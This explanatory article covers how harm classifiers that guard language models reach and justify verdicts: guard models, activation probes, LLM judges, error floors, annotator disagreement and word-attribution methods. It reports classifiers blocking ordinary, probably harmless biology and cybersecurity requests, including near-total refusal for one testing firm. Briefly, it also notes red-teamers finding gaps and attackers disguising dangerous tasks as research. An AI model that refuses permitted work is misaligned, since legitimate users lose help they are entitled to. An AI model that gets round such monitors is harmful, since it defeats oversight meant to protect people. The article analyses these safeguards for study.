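# Explaining automated harm classifiers: can their verdicts be justified by features of outputs?

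## How a harm classifier reaches a verdict

A harm classifier is an automated system that labels text written by or sent to an AI model as harmful or not. Companies that offer large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, run harm classifiers as an extra defence. Models are trained to decline dangerous requests, but this training sometimes fails, and some users work hard to get around it. When the classifier flags a text, the company's software may block the answer, hand the request to a less capable model, or log the exchange for later review.

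A harm classifier's verdict is the label it gives a text. Usually the classifier computes a score and flags the text if the score reaches a preset threshold. The verdict is based on a policy, the written rules for which content counts as harmful, though classifier designs differ a good deal in how they incorporate it.

People affected by a verdict tend to want a reason for it. The obvious place to look is in output features, which are properties that anyone can check in the text, such as a word, a topic or an instruction it contains. It is hard to say whether these features can justify a verdict, because what caused the verdict is different from what would make it correct. For example, a classifier might flag a recipe for nerve gas because it contains a chemical name that also appears in school textbooks. The name is a poor indicator of harm, but the verdict is still correct, and it is justified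 if there is good reason to think it correct.

### Four designs in use

Many harm classifiers are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to classify harm. A developer can build one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled texts until it outputs the right label for new texts. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual task, in which the guard model receives the user's prompt and the protected model's response, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The paper reports that existing guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard series, returned labels without reasons. Getting a score as well takes little extra computation, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece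 of a word). The developer can read the probability of the token "unsafe" where the label belongs and compare it with the threshold.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a fine-tuned classifier from the AI company Anthropic that reads prompt and output together. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the protected model writes it, each batch in the context of the conversation so far. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A score above that threshold places an exchange among roughly the most suspicious thousandth of ordinary traffic, but it does not show that the exchange is more likely than not harmful.

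A fine-tuned guard model's policy is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing a rule generally means training again. Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, take the policy as part of the input. The operator supplies a written policy and the text to classify, which may be a prompt, an output or a whole conversation, and the model writes out some reasoning and then a label. The operator can change a rule by editing the written policy. These models often give no numerical score, although an operator can derive one from token probabilities or from how often repeated runs agree.

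A probe does without the separate language model. While the protected model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, layer by layer, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. They can carry information about everything the model has processed so far, prompt and partial output alike. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which at token t computes

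p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

where a(t) is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In words, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and turns the sum into an estimate of the probability of harm. One odd token can push the sum up, so in training they average it over a window of 16 tokens, and in live use they keep a running average. What the weights mean, if anything, is a separate problem.

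Probes are attractive because they need little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe across all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In their final system, the probe monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw sum plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two works well partly because they make different mistakes, but it also makes explanation harder, because any account of why the system flagged an answer has to cover two mechanisms with different inputs. The probe also learned what counts as harmful from labels that another classifier had produced.

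A general model can act as a judge without special training. Someone prompts it with the text, some instructions and perhaps a scoring guide, and asks for an assessment. Cunningham and colleagues grade the results of their attack tests this way. A language model writes a rubric for each dangerous question, and several further calls to a model check how many of the rubric's criteria the answer meets. The answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The judge runs after the tests, so speed and cost matter less than they do in live traffic. Its verdicts are easier to inspect than a bare score because a person can check each criterion against the output. However, a language model decides whether each criterion is met, and that decision is no more transparent than any other a language model makes.

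### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a classifier checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags (false positives), here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or 31%.

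When the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier still flags every output it flagged before, and it flags some new ones. If it now flags 98 of the harmful outputs and 990 of the harmless ones, recall rises to 98%, the false positive rate rises to 10%, and precision drops to 9%.

Precision is the chance that a flag picked at random is right, so it matters most to someone who has just received one. It depends heavily on how common harm is. If half the outputs in a collection are harmful, the precision of the original classifier, with its 90% recall and 2% false positive rate, rises to about 98%. Benchmark results should therefore be read with care. Liu and colleagues compare guard models by F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low when either is low. Llama Guard 3 scored 65 out of 100 at labelling responses, while GPT-4o, a general model prompted for the job, scored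 69, or 74 when it reasoned step by step first. Those models are now well out of date, but even a current model's F1 score from a test set rich in harmful examples would not carry over to ordinary traffic.

Companies often publish the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that the blended system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%, but the figure puts almost no limits on recall or precision.

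### From written rules to a blocked answer

The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful example because the company has described how it works. Anthropic deliberately made the classifier broad at launch, so that most requests about biology and chemistry would "fall back" to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that all of Fable 5's safeguards together fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the testing firm Vals AI was refused on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

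Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision that followed in August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, its name for the policy, to add detailed exemptions for benign uses. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. It checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research content, meaning material that could serve either a medical project or a weapon. The new version was meant to allow ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

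In this pipeline, the constitution affects the classifier's verdicts only through the training examples that Anthropic made from it. Nothing in the process as described requires the classifier to look up a rule when a request arrives, so there may be no fact about which rule it applied. To determine which rule the flagged text breaks, someone has to compare the text with the constitution, and the classifier's score is little help.

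The classifier also learns to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of this, for the company's similar classifiers in cybersecurity. On a scale from clearly benign to clearly harmful requests, with ambiguous ones in between, Anthropic starts blocking well before the ambiguous region. It calls the band of blocked requests that it considers likely benign the safety margin. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to slip past, and a user who finds a small gap in the classifier will often get only harmless requests through. Anthropic accepts the needless blocks because it regards a missed request for weapons help as potentially catastrophic.

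The biology classifier also has a safety margin, though the August retraining narrowed it. The developer's best guess is that a text inside the margin is harmless. Blocking the text may still be sensible, but the flag is probably false as a verdict that the text is harmful, and no feature of the output will make that verdict true.

Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests after an update. If 1,000 requests a day fell back before the update, about 150 would do so after it. The company presents this as a large cut in false positives, which seems likely given how broad the first version was. But the percentage measures only how often the classifier fires, so it can't be used to determine how many of the other 850 requests were harmless, whether recall changed, or whether the classifier became any easier to explain.

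The number of false positives depends on whether blocks inside the safety margin are counted. The August announcement counts them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which kept the same biology safeguards, describes false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which, read literally, excludes them. The broader count is more useful for judging verdicts because it includes any harmless text that the classifier flags, whether or not the developer meant to catch it. The distinction still matters because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November model also has strong biology safeguards.

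According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. A block that comes before the answer starts is hard to justify by features of the output, because there is no output yet. The justification would have to rest on the prompt and on what the model would probably have written.

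### What a request for a reason can mean

Suppose a student pastes a lecture handout into Fable 5, asks for a summary, and sees the conversation switch to Opus 5. If the student asks why, they could be asking what caused the classifier's score. A good answer might then name a phrase in the handout without which the score would have stayed below the threshold. They might instead want to know which rule was broken, and then the answer should cite a line of the policy and the passage that falls under it. Or they might want a claim they can check against the handout and contest if it is wrong, such as the claim that page three gives growth conditions for a dangerous pathogen.

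An answer that meets one of these demands can fail the others. A full printout of a probe's weights and activations would show exactly what caused its score, but the student couldn't use it. A rule may fit the handout perfectly without having influenced the score. If the handout falls in the safety margin, the score has a cause, but the handout may not have broken any rule.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the verdict, and plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the classifier flagged the handout because of the words "gain of function", but the explanation attached to the flag is "describes how to grow a pathogen". The handout does describe that, so a biologist would find the explanation plausible. But it is unfaithful, because deleting the growing instructions leaves the score unchanged, while deleting the three words lowers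 it. The explanation might still be a decent reason to think the verdict correct, so a test of faithfulness cannot settle whether a verdict is justified.

It is easy to produce convincing explanations in bulk that don't show how a verdict was reached. Liu and colleagues built a guard model that writes out reasoning steps along with its labels. To get training examples, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and had it write the steps in between, about 460,000 of them for 127,000 examples. GPT-4o wrote these steps to fit labels it already had, so however sensible they are, they can't be a record of how anyone reached those labels. A guard model trained on them learns to write steps that fit a label, and whether those steps also determine the label it gives to a new text has to be tested separately.

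## Whether harm can be read off an output

Anthropic has used two examples to explain why harmful and beneficial uses of AI in biology are hard to tell apart. The first is that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A paragraph on how to culture it would be as useful to an attacker as to a vaccine team, and every feature of the output would be the same in both cases. The second is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who found their notes without knowing who wrote them might reasonably have suspected the writers of planning to poison someone.

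According to the context argument, such cases show that harmfulness is a property of a text in a situation, with a particular reader who wants it for something, rather than of the text itself. If that is right, a classifier given only the output lacks information it needs, and simple arithmetic shows the effect of lacking it.

### The lowest possible error rate

Take one output that turns up in many contexts, and let q be the share of them in which it is harmful, meaning that the person who receives it will use it to hurt someone. A classifier that sees only the output has the same input every time, so it gives the same verdict every time. If the verdict is "harmless", it is wrong in a share q of the contexts. If the verdict is "harmful", it is wrong in the other 1 − q. Therefore

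error rate ≥ min(q, 1 − q)

Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. A classifier that flags the output with probability r has an error rate of r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, which lies between q and 1 − q.

With q = 0.02, 20 of every 1,000 appearances are harmful. Passing the output every time produces 20 errors and flagging it every time produces 980, so the lowest possible error rate is 2%. With q = 0.4, passing it every time produces 400 errors and flagging it every time produces 600, so the lowest possible rate is 40%, not much better than tossing a coin. A bigger classifier or more training data would not lower either rate.

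Across all traffic, the floor is the average of min(q, 1 − q), weighted by how often each output appears. Most outputs are things like spreadsheet formulas and cover letters, with q close to zero, so the overall floor could be tiny even if the floor for virology is high. A low overall error rate is therefore little evidence of accuracy on the outputs people are most likely to argue over.

The verdict with the fewest errors may also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a fraction q of an output's uses are harmful, and missing a harmful use is k times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is then the better policy whenever kq is greater than 1 − q. At q = 0.02 that means any k above 49, which doesn't seem unreasonable for help with a biological weapon. The company would then be right to block the output even though the verdict "harmful" would be wrong 98% of the time. Anthropic's safety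 margin is based on much the same trade-off.

A policy can avoid the floor by defining harm through content. Suppose it prohibits any protocol for growing a listed pathogen, regardless of who asks. Then q is always 0 or 1, and anyone can check the verdict against the text. The drawback is that "harmful" now means "of a prohibited kind", so a flag on the vaccine team's protocol is correct. Anthropic's biology policy works partly like this. It covers dual-use research, so the company doesn't count blocking a legitimate virologist as a false positive. A policy could also define harm by an output's predicted effects, but those effects depend on who reads the output.

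Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with far less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful text, and this limit is separate from the problem of context.

### Reading the output with the conversation

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one that read only the output. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and output together. Without any special training, they ran their existing prompt classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the exchange as it grew. This used about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model now read the outputs.

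The change seems to have helped. Testers trying to get past the safeguards found 2 serious gaps in 226,000 queries, roughly half the older system's rate of 13 in 695,000. But a rate based on only 2 gaps is uncertain. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

Extra information can't raise the error floor, since a classifier could always ignore it. How far it lowers the floor depends on the conversations. Suppose the output with q = 0.4 appears equally often in two kinds of conversation, and is harmful 70% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. The classifier can flag it in the first kind and pass it in the second, with error rates of 30% and 10%. This lowers the floor from 40% to 20%.

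Seeing the conversation may not lower the error floor for the output with q = 0.02. If one conversation in ten looks suspicious, and the output is harmful in 11% of those and 1% of the rest, "harmless" is still the better guess in both groups, so the floor stays at 2%. A company might sensibly block the output in the suspicious conversations anyway, but 89% of those blocks would stop harmless uses.

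Users write their half of the conversation, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If an attacker sends the same prompt a vaccine researcher would have sent and gets the same answer, a classifier that reads only the conversation can't tell the two cases apart. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the conversation. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program uses such information to give life science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. The same prompt and answer could then be blocked for one user and allowed for another.

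An exchange classifier can pass a paragraph in one conversation and flag it in another, so a feature of the paragraph, such as the fact that it gives the incubation temperature, can't be the whole reason for the flag. A fuller reason would connect the paragraph to the prompt, for example that it supplies the step the user needed for a stated plan. Reviewers can check that kind of reason, but only if they see the prompt as well as the output.

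The training labels are no more specific. Cunningham and colleagues give each exchange a single label, harmful or not, and train their probes on the same kind of label. These labels don't record which sentence made the exchange harmful, or whether the harm was in the request or the answer. A classifier may still learn to react to the right passage without labels that identify it.

### Whether "harmful" has a neutral definition

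The context argument would not apply to a classifier with access to everything relevant: the output, the conversation, who is asking and what they will do next. Even then, it might be impossible to describe in neutral terms what all harmful outputs have in common, and a debate in moral philosophy gives some reason to think so.

The debate mostly concerns thick concepts, such as cruel, generous and tactful, which seem both to describe an action and to evaluate it. "Wrong" and "good" are thin because they evaluate without describing much. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that an evaluative term may group things that no neutral description would. Roberts, in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains how this fits with the common view that two actions can't differ morally unless they differ factually. That view requires a factual difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't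 cruel, but it doesn't require all cruel acts to share a factual feature.

Väyrynen quotes an example from Margaret Little in *Shapelessness in Context*. A person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or leaving a friend off the guest list for a party. A spinal tap hurts more than some of these but isn't cruel. It is hard to say what unites the three cruel acts without using "cruel" or a similar word. Philosophers call an evaluative concept shapeless if nothing neutral unites all and only its instances. Calling a concept shapeless makes a claim about the world as well as about vocabulary, so inventing a new neutral word wouldn't help.

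The main argument in this area is about what an outsider could learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the example of "lewd". If "lewd" were just a neutral description with disapproval added, someone who couldn't even imagine the sexual morality behind the word could still learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. Many philosophers find this implausible and conclude that nobody can split the concept into a neutral description with exactly the same instances and a separate attitude. Shapelessness would explain the outsider's failure, since there would be no neutral pattern to pick up, but it remains a conjecture. Roberts grants that nobody has established it, and that McDowell himself only meant to remove a prejudice against it.

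Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how strongly facts influence moral judgement. We think it wrong that someone broke a promise, then right when we hear that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we hear that many more people died as a result. According to Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, they argue against shapelessness on the grounds that people learn moral concepts from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new ones. They think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern, even if it is a long and messy one of the form "this, or that, or the other".

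Jonathan Dancy, a prominent defender of the opposing view that morality has no general principles, replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that we cannot infer similarities of this sort from the fact that people learn by example. Tsu also uses an objection from Garfield, who argued that a pattern people can learn has to be short and clear, so someone should have stated it by now. Nobody has done so even for "game". This objection looks weaker than it did in 2000, because neural networks now routinely learn patterns that no one can write down. Whether people learn moral concepts in a similar way is still an open question.

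Other critics accept that the outsider would fail, but deny that this makes the concept impossible to analyse. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a proposal by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On their account, calling a distribution of goods "distributively just" means that it is good and that it has some unspecified features that make any distribution with them good. The neutral part of the meaning identifies only the kind of thing under discussion. Finding out which distributions qualify takes a value judgement about which features make a distribution good.

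Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with values. People struggle to define "cruel" without using the word itself or relying on a prior grasp of it, but they have the same trouble with "painful", "horse" and "red". If ordinary descriptive terms are also hard to define in this way, we can learn little about evaluation in particular from the difficulty of defining "cruel".

"Harmful" seems to be a thick concept, although a fairly descriptive one. When people call something harmful, they mean that it causes damage, and they usually condemn it too. Elstein and Hurka's analysis fits many harm policies rather well. For example, a biology policy can define the type of content it covers in neutral terms, but someone still has to judge which content of that type is too dangerous to give out, and a list of neutral features won't replace that judgement.

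For justifying verdicts, Väyrynen's point seems the most important. We can have good reason to believe there is a horse in the field without having a definition of "horse". Similarly, a particular output can be harmful because of features that anyone can check, even if no formula covers every harmful output. Turning such a reason into a rule would be risky if harm is shapeless, because "it names a growth medium" may be a good reason to flag one protocol but no reason to flag a school handout. Shapelessness would therefore be a bigger problem for checklists than for case-by-case reasons.

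A good harm classifier usually can't stand in for the outsider whose success would be evidence against shapelessness. Most guard models are built from language models that learned from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people calling things cruel, kind and dangerous. A fairer test would give a very simple model a list of neutral features and see how well it predicts the labels that people assign.

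### Where the labels come from

Research on annotators comes close to that test. Annotators are people, or increasingly language models, who label texts as safe or unsafe. Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote and train a classifier on the resulting labels, so the classifier's verdicts reflect the annotators' idea of harm.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why annotators disagree. Some annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. Sometimes the policy is vague enough to allow several readings. And some annotators have different values, so they would disagree even if the text and the policy were perfectly clear.

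Asking annotators to explain their labels is expensive, and people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels. They had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and responses, and merged similar items into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". They then used software that compares meanings to mark which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The concepts are supposed to be factual. They show that a text mentions a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful.

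Oesterling and colleagues tried two kinds of small model on these features. One adds up weights for the concepts present, and no weight can be negative, so a concept can only make a text look less safe. The other is a set of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B, or if C". Both classify a text as safe by default. To check that the method recovers real differences, they told GPT-4o to label texts once as an annotator who considers weapons safe and once as an annotator who considers drugs safe. As expected, the model fitted to the first set of labels did not use the weapon concepts, and the model fitted to the second did not use the drug concepts.

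Five language models labelled responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. If every response has one correct label, at least one model in a pair is wrong whenever the two disagree, so their error rates must average at least 5–10%. The models came from the GPT-4o and Qwen families and are long out of date, so newer ones may agree more. Oesterling and colleagues expect human annotators to disagree more than the models did.

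The small models reproduced between 71% and 91% of the labels, depending on the annotator and the dataset. The paper's summary gives a figure of over 80%, which is true of only some annotators. The rules did best on the human labels that came with BeaverTails, matching 91% of them. With the same list of concepts, they matched 77% of the human labels in a second collection, WildGuardMix. Accuracy somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because a model that defaults to "safe" is counted as correct on every safe text. The rules caught only 47% of the responses that one annotator had marked unsafe.

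This is at best a suggestive test of shapelessness. Neutral features work fairly well for drugs and weapons, where the mention of a substance often indicates harm. The rules' errors could be due to careless annotation, a poor list of concepts or a real lack of any neutral pattern, and the accuracy figures can't show which.

The study of human annotators used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. The raters saw the whole conversation but judged only the model's response. Safety experts supplied a reference label for each conversation. Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules fitted to each rater with those fitted to the experts to see where they differed.

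Some raters had flagged conversations in which the user was offensive and the model responded safely. They were rating the whole exchange, which was a mistake under these instructions but would have been correct under the ones implied by Cunningham and colleagues' labels. Other raters flagged responses that changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said, or that asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered these responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the policy, which didn't specify whether deflecting is good enough.

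Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences in values by fitting rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the model talked warmly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the model suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, while raters with no more than a high school education called it safe. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these differences. With only 350 conversations, some of the rules may rest on very few cases.

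The sorting into three causes is less secure than the measurements. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted models show what annotators disagree about but not why. A rater who flags a change of subject may have misread the task, may have found the policy unclear, or may believe that letting a bigoted remark pass is itself harmful. They also accept that vagueness and differences of value overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. The features for DICES were not all neutral either. They include "kind and empathetic", and kindness is a standard example of a thick concept, so rules built from such features can't show that harm has a neutral definition.

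Why raters disagree still matters for whether a verdict is justified. If the raters who objected had misread the task, their votes are no reason to doubt the expert label. If the policy was vague, there may be no right answer about what it requires until someone revises it. If the raters have different values, a verdict can be justified only by a standard that someone has chosen, and the people affected may reject that standard. Majority voting removes the information needed to distinguish these cases. A response that 62 of the 123 raters consider unsafe gets the same label as one that all 123 do.

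## Explaining a verdict by the words that moved the score

Feature attribution methods try to identify which words in a text produced a particular verdict. They give each part of the input a number for its share in the score. Well-known examples are Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients, none of which is specific to harm classifiers.

An invented case is enough to see how they work. A coding assistant writes "kill the process", the usual way of telling someone to stop a running program. A harm classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives these scores to the output and to versions of it with words removed:

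| Content words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "kill" alone | 0.7 |
| "process" alone | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.2 |

The classifier correctly passes the output, although it would have flagged "kill" on its own.

Deleting words one at a time is the obvious way to measure each word's share of a change in score, but the shares may not add up to the whole change. Deleting "kill" lowers the score by 0.1 and deleting "process" raises it by 0.5, so their shares would be +0.1 and −0.5, which add up to −0.4. But the two words together raised the score by 0.1.

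### Shapley values

The Shapley values of the words in a text add up to the difference between the text's score and the score with no words. They come from a 1953 game theory paper about how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. For a text, the method adds the words one at a time, starting from none, and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, and a word's Shapley value is the average change it makes.

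Two words can be added in two orders. If "kill" comes first, it adds 0.6 and "process" then subtracts 0.5. If "process" comes first, it adds nothing and "kill" then adds 0.1. The average for "kill" is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = +0.35, and the average for "process" is (−0.5 + 0) / 2 = −0.25. They sum to 0.1, the actual change in the score.

For a text of n words, let v(S) be the score when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

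φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. The second bracket is the change from adding the word to that set. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those words come before it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version called SHAP and gave the main argument for it. They list three properties that a set of shares ought to have, and only Shapley values have all three. The shares plus a starting value should add up to the score. A feature missing from the input should get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its share should not fall.

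The uniqueness result doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent. Someone could delete the word, cover it with a neutral marker, or average over the words that might have stood in its place. Lundberg and Lee average, taking the remaining words into account, but they often treat the features as independent to make the calculation manageable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that averaging with and without this assumption gives different Shapley values unless the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. The Shapley values are therefore unique only after someone has chosen a definition of absence.

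Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of a text's words. Twenty words have over a million subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample. The classifier must also give the same text the same score every time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that some of the guarantees can fail for language models whose answers vary randomly between runs. That would affect a guard model that writes out reasoning before its label, but not a probe.

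### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates the classifier near one text with a much simpler model. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a formula of the form

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where each z is 1 if the word is present in the copy and 0 if not. LIME picks the weights that make the following sum as small as possible, using no more than a set number of words:

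Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy z, g(z) is the formula's estimate of that score, and the weights w are the explanation. The factor π(z) = exp(−D² / s²) gives more influence to copies close to the original, where D is a copy's distance from the original and s controls how quickly the influence fades.

LIME's results depend on how the versions are weighted. If all four versions of "kill the process" count equally, LIME's formula gives "kill" +0.35 and "process" −0.25, the same as the Shapley values. If a version instead counts half as much for each word it is missing, "kill" gets +0.27 and "process" gets −0.33, so "process" is now the more important word, although the classifier hasn't changed. The formula also gives the full output a score of 0.26 instead of the true 0.2, because no formula of this type can match all four scores.

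Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's calculation produces Shapley values under one particular weighting, and they object that LIME's usual weighting is a rule of thumb. Results for long texts can also vary because LIME can try only a random sample of deletions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Integrated gradients

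The first two methods need only the classifier's scores. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one input number changes. It fails as a measure of importance when the score has levelled off. The paper gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the entire score.

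Their solution is to measure the gradient all the way along a path. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method begins from a baseline that stands for the absence of any content, such as a list of zeros for every word, and moves in a straight line to the real text. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

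In this formula, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, F is the score, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A word's share is the sum of the formula's results for each number in its embedding. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough, so the method takes much less computation than exact Shapley values.

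To apply integrated gradients to the example, we can represent each word by a variable that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function 0.1 + 0.6k − 0.5kp, with k for "kill" and p for "process", gives all four scores in the table. Integrated gradients then assigns +0.35 to "kill" and −0.25 to "process", as before. But 0.1 + 0.6k − 0.5kp² also gives all four scores, and for that function the shares are +0.43 and −0.33. The two functions differ only when p is strictly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to no possible text. So the shares depend partly on how the classifier scores inputs that can never occur.

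### What one number per word leaves out

Someone who sees +0.35 for "kill" and −0.25 for "process" can correctly conclude that, on average, "kill" pushed the score up, "process" pushed it down, and the two nearly cancelled out. That is a reasonable first explanation of why a text containing "kill" got through.

The numbers don't show that "process" has no effect of its own. It lowers the score by 0.5 when "kill" is present and by nothing when "kill" is absent, and never by 0.25. The size of this interaction is

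0.2 − 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.5

which is the score with both words, minus the two single-word scores, plus the score with neither. Anyone who took −0.25 as a property of the word would wrongly expect adding "process" to some other text to make it look safer.

The shares also don't determine the scores. A second classifier could give "kill" alone 0.9 and "process" alone 0.3, with the other two scores unchanged. "Process" on its own would then raise the score slightly, whereas it has no effect on its own in the first classifier. Yet in both classifiers, the Shapley values are +0.35 for "kill" and −0.25 for "process".

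One remedy is to attribute the score to combinations of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer passages, covering the same number of tokens in each for a fair comparison. For the invented output, a pair explanation could show the −0.5 directly. But a 300-word answer has 44,850 pairs of words, and some interactions involve more than two words.

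People who annotate texts by hand face the same problem. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of about 6,000 prompts with the relevant passages marked. Under its guidelines, annotators should mark "kill the lights" in the prompt "How do I kill the lights?" as one harmless phrase and should not mark "kill" as a crime. This reading seems right, but a list of separate word scores cannot express it.

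Different methods also explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, since each measures something slightly different. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given a simple example, in which the score is the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

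### Attributions for a toxicity classifier

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied Shapley values and integrated gradients to a classifier of toxic comments. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, on 20,000 items from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news websites. People wrote these comments, so the results apply to AI outputs only by analogy.

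On 4,000 test comments, Dhara and Sheth's classifier caught 196 of the 316 toxic ones and flagged 118 harmless ones. It was right 94% of the time, while one that flagged nothing would have been right 92% of the time. Its F1 score for toxic comments was 0.62.

Dhara and Sheth describe false positives in which a single loaded word in a political or emotional comment received most of the credit for the flag. One was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". The toxic comments that the classifier missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical, and their attributions were weak and spread out. Shapley values usually concentrated the credit on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread it more widely.

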